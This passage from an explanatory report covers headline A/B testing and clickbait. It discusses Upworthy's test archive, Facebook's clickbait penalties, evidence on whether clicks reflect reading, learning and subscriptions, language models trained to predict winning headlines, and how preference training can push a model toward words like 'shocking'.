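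Competition for attention, a common explanation for longer headlines, doesn't always make titles longer. Nickl and colleagues point out that the titles of English novels got shorter in the 18th and 19th centuries as the market grew. They suggest that a book title had to be memorable, while an online headline only has to hold attention for a moment.

The researchers think headlines probably adapted to the internet, but say they can only speculate about how. In *Online headlines shift from concise to click-worthy*, a press release about the study, the Max Planck Society attributes more of the change to measuring clicks. To isolate the effect of testing, researchers would need to know when each outlet started testing. Testing would be a more likely cause if headlines changed faster at outlets that had just started than at similar outlets that hadn't.

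### Did readers tire of it?

Some people found the style annoying. Downworthy, a browser extension, replaced words such as "Awesome" in clickbait headlines. Upworthy later acknowledged that "You won't believe what happens next" had become a way to mock its headlines.

Robertson and colleagues suggest that fatigue could also explain why Upworthy's click rates fell over time. But the stories may have become less appealing, or Facebook may have sent different visitors. Upworthy also changed its page layout during those years, which could have made the headlines easier or harder to notice.

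To show that readers tired of a particular feature, researchers would have to find that its advantage within tests shrank. Suppose a teasing headline has a click rate of 1.8% and a plainer one 1.5%. If the rates later fall to 1.2% and 1.0%, the teasing headline's rate is still 20% higher.

The main studies of Upworthy's wording don't establish whether this advantage shrank. In Robertson and colleagues' main model, a negative word has the same effect throughout, and Aubin Le Quéré and Matias's model doesn't include time. *TEA-Time* studies change over time in groups of similar headlines, but not in features such as curiosity gaps. Its forecasts based on changes in a group's overall click rate were more precise but biased, while those based on repeated comparisons between groups followed the later results more closely. A fall in overall click rates is therefore a poor guide to whether one kind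 of headline is losing its advantage.

Chartbeat's steady lifts over a site's first two years of testing don't rule out reader fatigue either. Each test compares headlines only with one another, so if readers lose interest in all of them equally, the lift stays the same.

Readers might also turn away because clickbait makes them trust the media less. Munger, Luca and colleagues (2020), in *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust, and Learning*, found no such effect. This doesn't rule out fatigue, because people can get bored with a style without losing trust. The researchers also found that older people and non-Democrats were more likely to consume clickbait. A site's clicks on such headlines could therefore rise or fall because its audience changed, without any change in readers' tastes.

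*The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines* (2019), a draft of the same study, suggests that clickbait itself also changed. It cites a 2016 New York Post headline, "Democrats are freaking out over a possible President Trump," which appeals to partisan emotion rather than leaving an information gap. The researchers thought this kind of clickbait had become prominent but knew of no published research to confirm it. They warned that online media change faster than academics can publish.

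### How did Facebook penalize clickbait?

Before Facebook acted against clickbait, its ranking helped clickbait spread. El-Arini and Tang (2014), in *News Feed FYI*, explained that clickbait posts tended to get many clicks, which moved them higher in feeds and showed them to more people. Publishers therefore had a reason to write teasing headlines even if they never ran a test. Facebook's ranking is a strong alternative to testing as an explanation for the style's popularity, but it could also have made testing more valuable, since extra clicks brought a larger audience.

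In a Facebook survey, people preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article 80% of the time. The August 2014 update used two signals to find links that attracted clicks but disappointed readers:

- **Time away from Facebook.** If people clicked a link and came straight back, Facebook took this as a sign that they hadn't found what they wanted.
- **Clicks compared with other reactions.** If many people clicked but few liked, commented on or shared the post, Facebook took this as a sign that the article wasn't valuable to them.

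Both signals could be wrong. Digiday pointed out that the first might penalize publishers that delivered the news efficiently, because readers would finish quickly. The second might underrate articles that readers valued but didn't want to discuss in public.

Two years later, Facebook was still getting complaints. Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016), in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed*, described a system that identified clickbait from the wording of headlines. Facebook had classified tens of thousands of headlines by whether they withheld information needed to understand the article or exaggerated it misleadingly. The system then identified phrases that were common in clickbait and absent from other headlines, much as a spam filter does. Facebook lowered the ranking of links from websites and Pages that consistently posted clickbait, and lifted the penalty if they stopped.

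Writers can evade a phrase filter by wording their teasers differently. Bilton (2017) reported for Nieman Lab that Facebook adjusted its ranking again in May 2017 to target headlines that withheld information or exaggerated.

Nickl and colleagues, citing earlier work by Munger, connect Upworthy's decline with Facebook's decision to weight other kinds of engagement above clicks. The 2014 update came seven months before Koechley's apology and could have contributed to the decline. The phrase filter came 17 months after the apology, too late to have prompted Upworthy's change of course. The archive's daily visitor counts could show whether traffic dropped after August 2014, but they couldn't show on their own whether Facebook was sending fewer people to Upworthy or people had lost interest in its stories.

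## Does a click show what readers value?

Facebook penalized clickbait because people kept clicking on links that disappointed them. It had counted those clicks correctly, but they were a poor sign of what people wanted.

A click-through rate can accurately measure something the publisher doesn't really want. Adding readers to a small test reduces noise, but it won't fix this problem and can even make the choice of headline worse.

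Suppose a publisher wants people to read its articles to the end. The table uses invented numbers to show the expected results for two headlines that each get the archive's average number of impressions.

| | Headline A | Headline B |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 3,569 | 3,569 |
| Clicks | 71 (2.0%) | 57 (1.6%) |
| Share of clickers who finish the article | 30% | 50% |
| Readers who finish | 21 (0.6%) | 29 (0.8%) |

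Headline A gets more clicks, but more readers finish the article under headline B. An editor who chooses by clicks will pick B, the better headline, in about one test in ten, and only by chance. With a hundred times as many readers, that editor would pick A almost every time. An editor who chooses by finished articles would pick B in about 84% of tests at the original size, and more often in larger ones.

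How much this matters depends on how often real headlines behave like A and B. The Upworthy archive can't show how often they do, because it records nothing after the click.

### What happens after the click

Chartbeat's chief executive, Tony Haile, said in Fortune (2014) that 55% of page views got less than 15 seconds of attention.

Even so, headlines that get more clicks usually seem to lead to more reading too. Digital Content Next (2017), a trade association for publishers, published Chartbeat's figures for tests in which an alternative headline beat the original. Clicks rose by 78% on average, and clicks followed by at least 15 seconds of reading rose by 71%. If both gains are measured against the original headline, the share of clickers who stayed that long fell by only about 4%.

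Some of this agreement arises because both numbers count the clicks that lead to reading, so a lucky run of clicks raises both. An average can also hide a few headlines that misled nearly everyone. Still, an editor choosing among a handful of headlines probably loses little reading by choosing based on clicks. A small mismatch between clicks and reading can become a large one when a system searches much harder for a high score.

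The gap looks wider when people choose between different articles. For *Quality Effects on User Preferences and Behaviors in Mobile News Streaming* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), three experts sorted 500 articles from a Chinese news app into high and low quality. When 32 people browsed lists of these articles, they clicked on 36.3% of the low-quality ones and 31.4% of the high-quality ones. In a week of the app's real traffic, the click rates were 15.4% for low-quality articles and 8.4% for high-quality ones.

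People read less of the low-quality articles and liked them less afterwards. On the topics that interested them most, their ratings of low-quality articles fell from 3.5 out of 5 before reading to 3.0 after, while their ratings of high-quality articles fell from 3.9 to 3.8. However, the experts counted an exaggerated or incomplete headline as a mark of low quality, so the low-quality group was bound to include a lot of clickbait.

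Clicks and subscriptions can also favor different stories. In *What do news readers want?*, Martin, Pfiffer and Vasserman (2026) followed 605 million article visits to a big-city US newspaper's website. Non-subscribers could read two to four articles in 30 or 60 days before a paywall blocked the next one. The site never showed them how many they had left, so the article the paywall blocked was close to random among people with similar reading habits. This let the researchers compare how much people would pay for different kinds of news.

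The more traffic an article drew, the smaller the share of readers blocked by the paywall who subscribed. Popular articles attracted casual visitors, who rarely subscribe. Readers were willing to pay roughly twice as much for the average article from the local news staff as for one from the entertainment staff. In the researchers' model, a newspaper that wanted the most traffic would move reporters from local news to entertainment, and one that wanted the most subscription revenue would do the opposite.

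This is good evidence against choosing stories by clicks, but weaker evidence against choosing headlines that way, because a headline that brings in many casual visitors may still bring in as many subscribers as one that doesn't.

Little public data connects headlines with return visits. Washington Post editors told the political scientist Matthew Hindman, whom Munger and colleagues cite, that headlines chosen for maximum clicks had lowered traffic because they put off the readers most likely to open a second or third article. Similarly, an analyst at the publisher DPG Media told smartocto, a company that sells audience analytics, that negative words won clicks but too much negative news could mean fewer returning visitors. Neither account includes figures.

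A test that ends after 20 minutes couldn't detect such an effect. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from technology companies, a change in how a social network ranks posts can take about a month to show half of its eventual effect on daily users. The paper also cites industry evidence that favoring high-quality content can keep more users in the long run, even when predicted engagement would favor other content.

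### Do people learn less?

In *The Attention–Information Tradeoff*, Serra-Garcia (2025) measured clicks and learning in the same experiment. Serra-Garcia hired 149 freelance writers to summarize research on cancer, sleep, vaccines and climate in a headline and three sentences. Some writers could earn a $5 tip if a reader then answered questions about the research correctly, and others if a reader chose to read more.

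Paying for clicks worked, raising the click rate from 20% to 25%. The summaries contained no more false statements, but they left out more of the facts. People who saw only the summary answered 51.5% of the questions correctly, down from 57%. Those who clicked got the full materials and did much better, so the extra clicks made up for part of the loss:

- writers paid to inform: 20% × 82% + 80% × 57% ≈ 62% correct
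- writers paid for clicks: 25% × 83% + 75% × 51.5% ≈ 59% correct

Serra-Garcia's own estimate of the overall drop is 2.8 percentage points, which chance could barely explain. The drop was larger, about 6 points, when writers were paid for summaries that looked likely to be shared. Both drops were between 2 and 3 points when people had to answer from memory.

The averages hide a difference between people who clicked and people who didn't. Three-quarters of the readers never clicked, and a click count leaves out whatever the headline did to them. In a further experiment, people who saw only the summaries written for clicks were more likely to believe that doctors officially recommended diets and treatments for which the research gave only early evidence. (GPT-3.5, an older language model, also left out facts when told to attract clicks, though the changes were smaller than with the human writers.)

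A misleading headline may also affect people who read the whole article. *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* reports an experiment in which 629 US adults saw one of three headlines, which were an accurate one, a question, and the exaggerated "White wine has a scary link to skin cancer." Half also got the article, which explained that the increase in risk was modest. In that half, people who saw either clickbait headline recalled fewer of the article's facts than people who saw the accurate one, but they were about as good at applying what they had read to a new case. The paper also reports a second experiment, with 1,674 people and three news topics, and concludes that a correction inside the article probably can't undo the headline's effect.

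By contrast, the study by Munger and colleagues that found no loss of trust in the media also found no effect on learning or hostility between parties. Everyone in its main comparison read the same article about US jobs figures. Some saw the headline "Trump economic policies working", while others saw "Democrats won't like this economic news: Trump policies working!" Other versions said the policies were not working. The study had complete answers from 1,608 people on Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small paid tasks, and 1,303 recruited through Facebook ads.

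These samples are large enough to make a big effect of a single headline unlikely. But the clickbait versions only added a partisan taunt, without withholding or distorting the main fact. Readers therefore had little to unlearn, which could explain why the wine study got a different result. The clickbait headlines also weren't very tempting, since people picked them slightly less than half the time when choosing between political headlines earlier in the survey.

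The Facebook sample was also supposed to represent people who click on attention-grabbing posts, but 31% of its participants dropped out when the survey asked them to open the article. Nobody in either sample saw clickbait day after day, which is what might wear down trust.

### Do people want what they click on?

The discussion so far assumes that reading and learning are what matter. A publisher could answer that readers should decide what matters, and that their clicks show what they have decided. Economists call this *revealed preference*, meaning what people's choices imply they want, as opposed to the *stated preference* they give in a survey.

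There is a good case for trusting behavior, because it's easy to say in a survey that you want more foreign news, but reading it takes time. Few people give ratings, and those who do may be unusual. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found that users gave a thumbs up or down to fewer than 2% of one tool's reports but clicked on links in at least 15%. People who clicked on links were also more likely to return to the tool than people who gave a thumbs up.

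People's stated interests are still informative. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the interests listed by 698 users of a personalized news service with the categories they clicked on. For 77% of users, the category they clicked on most was among their stated interests, compared with 55% to 62% when the researchers shuffled the lists. But on average, only 23% of the categories on either of a user's two lists were on both.

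People can't foresee everything that will interest them, so clicking on something they didn't list isn't necessarily a mistake. The stronger objection to revealed preference is that people sometimes choose things they don't want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a party guest who eats most of a bowl of potato chips. A host who takes this as a request for more will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone takes it away.

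They turn this into a model of a person looking through posts. After each post, there is a probability p that impulse carries the person on to the next one, whether or not they want to continue. Otherwise they stop and think, and leave if they have had enough. The average number of posts they view after having had enough is

p / (1 − p)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person wants ten posts on average. Each is worth 1.5 to them and takes time worth 1. Any further posts are worth nothing but still take time.

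| p | Average posts viewed | Net value of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 19 | −4 |

As the posts get harder to resist, visits get longer but the person gets less out of each one. Somewhere above p = 0.8, visiting is no longer worthwhile, and a person who realizes this will quit altogether. Until then, the site's engagement numbers would keep improving. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that this isn't true of all content. When a site increases engagement by making its posts more valuable, people are happier too.

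Experiments on curiosity suggest that headlines can exploit a similar impulse. In *Urges now, interests later* (2025), Dan, Leshkowitz and colleagues distinguish interest, which is fairly stable, from urge, which rises and fades quickly. You might have a lasting interest in science and a sudden urge to find out where a celebrity is. In their experiments, 702 people chose between the answer to a question that aroused a strong urge and the answer to a question that aroused a strong interest. They were biased toward the urge question when the answer would come right away, which is the kind of choice a headline test measures.

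None of this shows how many clicks on real headlines people regret, which is hard to measure. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) showed young adults a mock feed of eight posts, then asked them to divide ten coins among the posts to show what they wanted in their ideal feed. It counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave it one coin or none. An even split would be 1.25 coins per post, so giving a post one coin was hardly rejecting it.

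The evidence supports treating a click as a sign of interest at that moment. Clicks don't show whether readers were glad they clicked, or whether people who didn't click got anything from the headline. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) points out that many newsletter subscribers just read the headlines, so their satisfaction may not show up in clicks.

### What do publishers measure instead?

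The simplest fix is to ignore clicks from readers who soon leave the article. Chartbeat counts a "quality click" when the visitor spends at least 15 seconds actively on the article, and a speaker in Chartbeat's *Webinar Recap* says its testing software favors headlines that get quality clicks as well as those that get clicks. A publisher in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) tracked how often readers canceled a click after opening an article. When it personalized the order of its articles, the click-through rate rose but the rate of canceled clicks didn't, which suggests that the extra clicks weren't simply mistakes.

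Fifteen seconds is a low bar, however. Readers can spend that long looking for a fact the headline withheld, and a writer can make sure they do by putting it near the end. Measuring total reading time instead would reward padding and penalize a clear article that answers the reader's question in the first paragraph.

YouTube lets creators test up to three titles, and the one with the highest watch time wins. YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails* explains that it uses watch time because a good title also helps people avoid the wrong video. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, the software compares watch time per impression, which is the click-through rate multiplied by the average viewing time per click. A title with a 4% click rate and four minutes of viewing per click averages 9.6 seconds per impression, so it beats a title with a 5% click rate and two minutes per click, which averages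 6 seconds.

Every title in a test leads to the same video, so padding the video can't favor one title over another. But a title can still keep people watching by promising something that only happens in the last minute. Creators who compare different videos by viewing time also have a reason to make them longer. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) argues that a long viewing time sometimes reflects wasted time and frustration.

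Subscriptions are harder to fake than clicks because people have to pay, but a publisher can inflate the count with cheap introductory offers. At the newspaper that Martin and colleagues studied, only about half of new subscribers stayed for at least a month after the introductory price ended. Counting only subscribers who renew would be a better measure, but it takes much longer.

Subscriptions are also rare, so counts of them are noisy. If one click in a thousand led to a subscription, a headline with Upworthy's average click rate would need about 3.6 million impressions to produce 54 subscriptions. The average arm got 54 clicks from only 3,569 impressions. No newsroom could test each headline this way. But researchers detected the effect of negative words by pooling thousands of tests, and a newsroom could do the same with subscriptions. It could keep choosing headlines by clicks, then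 use the pooled results to see whether the kinds of headlines that get more clicks also bring in people who subscribe and stay.

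## Can a language model predict which headline will win?

A publisher can also pool the click data from its past tests to train a reward model that scores new headlines before any reader sees them.

The wording features described earlier predicted the winner only about 54% of the time, but a language model processes the whole headline and may detect much more. Its accuracy depends mostly on whether it has been trained on test results or just prompted to pick a winner.

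### How a model learns from clicks

Jung and An started with Qwen3-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters. Their prompt gives the model one headline, asks whether a reader would click it, and requests the answer "click" or "skip". The headline's score, ℓ, is the log-odds that the model assigns to "click" over "skip". The predicted click rate for headline j of story i is

rᵢⱼ = σ(αᵢ + ℓ(headline j))

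Here σ turns log-odds into a probability, and αᵢ is the appeal of the story itself. If a headline got c clicks from n impressions, training tries to maximize the sum over all headlines of

c log r + (n − c) log(1 − r)

This sum is largest when the predicted rates fit the recorded counts. At each training step, the software finds the αᵢ that best fits each story, then adjusts about 44 million added weights while the original eight billion stay fixed.

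The story terms, the αs, account for differences in popularity between stories, so a headline doesn't score higher just because its subject is popular. Suppose two headlines for a popular story have click rates of 3.0% and 2.4%, and two for a dull story have 1.0% and 0.8%. The better headline in each pair leads by about 0.23 in log-odds, so the model should learn the same difference in ℓ from both pairs.

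Jung and An also trained the model a second way, by showing it several headlines from a test together and having it match each one's share of the click rates. The two methods are nearly the same mathematically when click rates are low and headlines get equal numbers of impressions.

### How often is the model right?

Jung and An used Upworthy's tests from before October 2014 for training and later ones to check the predictions, leaving out the months with doubtful randomization. They took the pair of headlines with the smallest p-value from each later test that had a statistically significant difference. This gave 2,892 pairs, and random guessing would pick the winner in half of them.

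| Method | Pairs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
| Classifier based on counts of words and two-word phrases | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown ten similar pairs with their winners | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked which headline got the higher click rate | 72.1% |
| Classifier based on sentence embeddings | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained on click counts | 83.2% |
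| Qwen3-8B, trained on shares of the click rates | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on click counts | 87.4% |

Training on clicks raised the 8B model's accuracy from little better than a coin flip to about 87%. Even a model with 0.6 billion parameters beat Opus, one of Anthropic's large commercial models, after training. The difference in accuracy between the two ways of training the 8B model could be due to chance.

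More elaborate prompting helped only a little. On a subset of 600 pairs, Opus was right 70.2% of the time with one quick answer and 73.7% with longer reasoning and a majority vote over five answers. More training data helped a lot, raising the accuracy of the 8B model trained on shares from 77.8% with a quarter of the tests to 84.5% with half of them.

The archive is public, so a model could have seen it before. Jung and An gave the untrained 8B model the first half of each of 600 headlines, and it completed only one exactly. They didn't run this test on the Claude models. But remembering the winners would have helped those models, so memorization can't explain why they did worse than the trained ones.

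### Why does it still miss the top headline?

The 87% figure makes the model look more accurate than it is, because it covers only the pairs in which one headline was most clearly better. It excludes a third of the later tests, which had no pair with a significant difference. Even among the included pairs, the 0.6B model was right 87.1% of the time in the third with the widest gaps in click rate and 79.8% in the third with the narrowest. The 54% for wording features came from a set that included near-ties, so subtracting it from 87% would overstate the improvement.

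An editor usually wants the best of several headlines. The 8B model trained on click counts picked the headline with the highest measured click rate in 47.0% of cases, compared with 25.1% for guessing. A correct pick requires ranking that headline above all the others, including any that are nearly as good.

Noise in the tests also limits the score. Based on the earlier estimates of how much headlines differ, even someone who knew each headline's true click rate would pick the measured winner in only about 60% to 67% of four-headline tests. The model's score is therefore somewhat more than halfway between guessing and the best achievable score.

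Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, and it scored 46.9% on their own selection of tests. They estimate that guessing would score 33%, so their result isn't directly comparable with Jung and An's. They conclude that language models can't replace headline experiments. Much of the apparent disagreement with Jung and An comes from the choice of measure, since the same model can score 87% on clearly separated pairs and 47% on naming the winner.

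### What do models get wrong when asked?

The untrained 8B model's clearest error was to favor question headlines, which tended to lose at Upworthy. In the 2,892 pairs, the correlation between having a question mark and winning was −0.17, while the correlation between having a question mark and being picked by the model was +0.08. Asking which headline had the higher click rate, instead of which one the model would click, didn't fix this. Jung and An fixed it by training the model on clicks to pick winners. When they then asked the original question again, the correlation for the model's picks was also about −0.17.

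For Opus the correlation was −0.07, which has the same sign as the correlation for readers but is less than half as strong. Random mistakes would also weaken a correlation, so this is weaker evidence of a bias than the small model's reversed sign. Opus also favored longer headlines more strongly than readers did.

Smaller and cheaper models gave inconsistent answers too. When Jung and An swapped the order of the two headlines, Claude Sonnet 5.5 picked the same headline in only 72% of pairs. A compressed version of Qwen3-8B, asked to answer as a reader, did so in 27%, so most of its picks depended on the order.

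When developers use a model's judgments in place of human ratings, collecting more votes from the model averages out random mistakes but not a preference that all the votes share. A reward model trained on those judgments could learn to reward question headlines even though readers clicked them less.

People might not predict the winner any better than models do. Ye and colleagues showed university students pairs of Upworthy headlines with significantly different click rates and asked which was catchier. The students picked the winner 45% of the time in one survey and 52% in another. Their tastes may have differed from those of Upworthy's readers a decade earlier, but the professional writers who judged Washington Post headlines did no better than guessing either. Click records contain information that researchers can't reliably get by asking people or models.

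### Can simulated readers replace a test?

A model's simulated clicks can also replace clicks from a real audience. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, examined when this gives the right answer. They took 417 Upworthy tests in which only one of the two most-shown versions had a question as its headline. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, predict each headline's click rate ten times, and averaged the predictions.

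Question headlines lowered the click rate among real readers by 0.116 percentage points. The model predicted a drop of 0.045 points, which is in the right direction but only 39% as large.

Persson and colleagues then trained a second model on human data to predict the real click rate from GPT-4o-mini's prediction, the headline's length, the week and the number of versions in the test. A straight-line correction still fell significantly short of the human effect. Two more flexible methods gave losses of 0.079 and 0.072 points, which are only 68% and 62% of the human effect. The paper describes the gap as closed because chance could explain the remaining difference.

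For this correction to work, two conditions must hold:

- **Surrogacy.** The model's prediction, together with the other known facts, must capture everything about how the change in the headline affects clicks.
- **Comparability.** The relationship between predictions and real clicks must be the same in the new setting as in the data used for the correction.

A publisher can check the assumptions behind simulated readers against old tests, but checking them for a new kind of headline requires showing that headline to people. Persson and colleagues write that tests on model responses are "correct only by assumption", while tests on humans are "correct by design". Simulated readers would save the most effort on new ideas, but the assumptions are also hardest to defend there.

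Real audiences are varied, so giving the simulated readers different backgrounds might improve the predictions. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* compared a panel of ten invented readers, loosely based on the demographics of US social media users at the time, with one generic reader. Each panel member scored every headline three times, and the generic reader scored it thirty times, so both methods used thirty scores per headline. The comparison covered 188 tests with clear winners.

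| Model | Panel named the winner | Generic reader named the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39.1% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0% | 61.7% |

The panel did worse with both models. It still did worse without the tests from months with doubtful randomization, although Gemini's gap could then be due to chance on two of the three measures of the full ranking. The study doesn't establish why. Role-play may add stereotypes that have little to do with clicking, or the generic reader may make better use of what the model has learned about headlines.

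The result also doesn't apply to every panel or every audience. In a comparison on Reddit titles, the panel picked the title with the best ratio of upvotes 40.3% of the time, and the generic reader 30.2%. But those titles weren't in randomized tests, and the two sets of data may not have been collected in the same way. Jung and An tried a more elaborate mixture of eight personas, each with examples of past winners. It got 71.0% of their subset of 600 pairs right, about the same as asking Opus once.

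### Does this work for watch time and other reactions?

Since clicks can mislead, a publisher might prefer to predict how long people stay. Jung and An tried this with data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app that had inserted some videos into people's feeds at random. They paired videos of similar length that the same person saw on the same day. The person had watched only one video in each pair to the end or for more than about 18 seconds, and the model had to predict which one.

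Given only the captions of two videos, an 8B model trained on watch records correctly predicted which one a viewer would keep watching 56.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sonnet, when prompted with the captions, got 53.5% on a smaller sample. Adding the viewer's recent watch history raised Sonnet's accuracy to 59.4% but hardly changed the trained model's. Captions apparently contain little information about whether someone will keep watching. But because each pair compared different videos, these results don't show whether a model could predict which title for the same video would lead to more viewing.

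The benefit of training varied for other reactions. The trained model and Sonnet predicted whether each of 200 new videos from another platform had a high or low ratio of likes to views. The trained model got 68% right from the title and category, and Sonnet got 59%. With written descriptions of a few frames added, the trained model got 78% and Sonnet got 58%. For clicks on a personalized news site, training gave no clear advantage once both models had the reader's click history. Both sites' recommendation systems influenced the likes and clicks, so these data are less reliable than Upworthy's randomized tests.

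### How LOLA uses predictions to steer a live test

If predictions are informative but often wrong, a publisher can use them as a starting point and let real readers correct them. Ye and colleagues designed a method called LOLA (LLM-Assisted Online Learning Algorithm) to do this. It works as follows:

1. Train a language model on past tests to predict each new headline's click rate.
2. Treat each prediction as if it came from earlier readers. In Ye and colleagues' tuning, 1,000 imaginary impressions worked best, so a prediction of 2% counts as 20 clicks from 1,000 impressions.
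3. When a reader arrives, calculate two optimistic estimates for every headline, one from real clicks alone and one that adds the imaginary clicks.
4. Take the lower of the two estimates for each headline, then show the reader the headline for which this figure is highest.
5. Record whether the reader clicked and repeat with the next one.

Suppose a headline has c clicks from n real impressions and a predicted rate of p, and the test has reached reader number t. The two estimates are

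U₁ = c/n + 0.08 × √(log t / n)

U₂ = (c + 1,000p)/(n + 1,000) + 0.08 × √(log t / (n + 1,000))

The second term in each is a bonus for uncertainty. It is larger for headlines that few readers have seen, so the method keeps showing them until there is enough evidence to drop them. Without imaginary impressions, this becomes the *upper confidence bound* algorithm, a standard method for adaptive tests.

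An invented example shows why LOLA takes the lower estimate. After 2,000 readers, headline A has 5 clicks from 500 impressions and a predicted click rate of 2%. Headline B has 27 clicks from 1,500 impressions and a predicted click rate of 1.5%.

| | Real clicks only (U₁) | With the prediction (U₂) | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline A | 1.99% | 2.24% | 1.99% |
| Headline B | 2.37% | 2.12% | 2.12% |

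With U₂ alone, the next reader would see headline A because the model predicted it would do well, but LOLA shows headline B. Taking the lower figure limits how long LOLA keeps showing a headline the model overrated.

Ye and colleagues compared LOLA with other methods in simulations based on Upworthy's tests. The standard A/B test split the first 20% of readers equally among the headlines and showed the winner to the rest. The table shows how many more clicks LOLA got.

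| Total readers per headline | Gain over a standard A/B test | Gain over an adaptive test without predictions | Gain over using predictions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.7% | 7.0% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 1.8% |
| 400 | 5.8% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.2% | 5.0% |

With very few readers, the test collects too few clicks to improve on the model's predictions, so LOLA does about as well as simply showing the headline the model picks. As the number of readers grows, clicks reveal the model's mistakes, and its predictions add less to an adaptive test. Upworthy's average test had 3,569 impressions per headline, well beyond the range in the table, so LOLA's gain over an ordinary adaptive test would probably have been smaller there. LOLA looks most useful for small sites and for stories that quickly go out of date.

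The simulations treated each headline's recorded click rate as its true rate. Luck accounts for some of the recorded differences, so the simulated headlines differed more than real ones do. This exaggerates the benefit of finding the winner, but it also makes the model's predictions look less accurate than they are. The net effect on LOLA's advantage is unclear, and a trial on live traffic would settle it.

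### What remains untested

Every headline result in this section comes from Upworthy, so none shows how well a model trained on one publisher's clicks would predict another's. Headline length had different effects at Upworthy and the Washington Post, which is one reason to expect a model to be somewhat less accurate on a publisher it wasn't trained on.

Within the archive, predictions stayed fairly accurate over time. Ye and colleagues' embedding-based model was nearly as accurate when they split the tests by date as when they split them at random. In a harder check, Jung and An trained two predictors only on tests from before late June 2013 and evaluated them on pairs from 2015. Accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points, and for the simpler predictor, more than half of the drop came from having less training data. But the archive ends in April 2015, so neither study shows whether the same wording still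 wins clicks.

The models were also tested only on headlines that people wrote and editors chose. Jung and An found that leaving all question headlines, or all first-person ones, out of training reduced accuracy on those formats only slightly, so the models can handle some unfamiliar styles. But headlines written by another model could differ in many ways at once, especially if that model is optimized for a high score. Jung and An suggest that a model trained on clicks could serve as the training target for a headline-writing model, but they didn't test this.

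## What happens when a language model is trained to write winning headlines?

Developers can also use headline tests to train a model to write headlines. They show it an article and the headlines tested for it, and training makes the model more likely to write headlines like the winners. In one study, a model tuned this way put "shocking" in 43.7% of its headlines, up from 0.7%. What readers clicked may explain part of the increase, and the arithmetic of the training method explains another part.

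### How direct preference optimization works

The method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Like the classic method, it seeks the highest average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. A four-step derivation shows why it can do this without a reward model:

1. Assume that every headline for an article has some reward r, and that headline 1 beats headline 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ turns log-odds into a probability.
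2. Work out which tuned model would be ideal under the classic method. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each headline y by a factor that grows with the reward, and Z rescales the results so that they add up to one:

   π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

3. Rearrange this to express the reward through the two models' probabilities:

   r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

4. Substitute this into step 1. Both headlines are for the same article, so they have the same Z, and it cancels.

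That leaves a loss for each pair, where w is the winning headline and l the losing one:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β log[π(l)/π_ref(l)])

At the start, the tuned model is usually a copy of the reference model, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Each training step makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely. Training gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

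The setting β controls how much a preference changes the model's writing. If headlines with some feature beat otherwise equal headlines at odds of *o* to 1, the ideal tuned model multiplies the odds of writing that feature by *o* to the power 1/β. At Upworthy, headlines with a negative word won 54.5% of the time, or at odds of 1.2 to 1. Training on that preference would multiply the odds of writing a negative word by 1.2 if β is 1, and by 6 if β is 0.1.

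In the standard recipe, the reference model writes both texts in a pair, and people then compare them. People wrote Upworthy's headlines, so a reference model might assign many of them low probability. For such cases, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training the reference model on the winning texts. With Upworthy's data, that step alone would teach the model much of the site's style.

### How one word spreads to every story

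In an invented example, "The Shocking Cost Of Water In This Town" beats "The Rising Cost Of Water In This Town" as the headline for an article about water bills. A language model writes a headline piece by piece, and the headline's probability is the product of its pieces' probabilities. The two headlines differ in only one word, so DPO reduces the loss mainly by making "Shocking" more likely after "The" and "Rising" less likely.

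Adjusting the model on one article's headlines also affects the headlines it writes for other articles, because it uses the same weights for all of them. An adjustment that makes "Shocking" more likely in a headline about water will usually make it slightly more likely in one about schools. If the word is more common in winners than in losers across many stories, these small changes add up.

The loss scores each pair of headlines separately, so it doesn't discourage repetition across stories. An editor who had used "shocking" in the last three headlines would probably try something else. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that DPO limits KL divergence only implicitly, through the reference model in the loss. Training compares the tuned model with the reference model only on the recorded headlines, not on what the tuned model writes for new stories.

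The loss also doesn't depend on how decisive a win was. Jung and An found that their click predictor became less accurate when they trained it on wins and losses instead of click counts. Because each pair has only one recorded winner, the loss keeps falling as the model widens the gap between the two headlines. Only pairs with the opposite result counteract this, so training for a long time can move a model further than the ideal formula implies.

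### The model that wrote "shocking"

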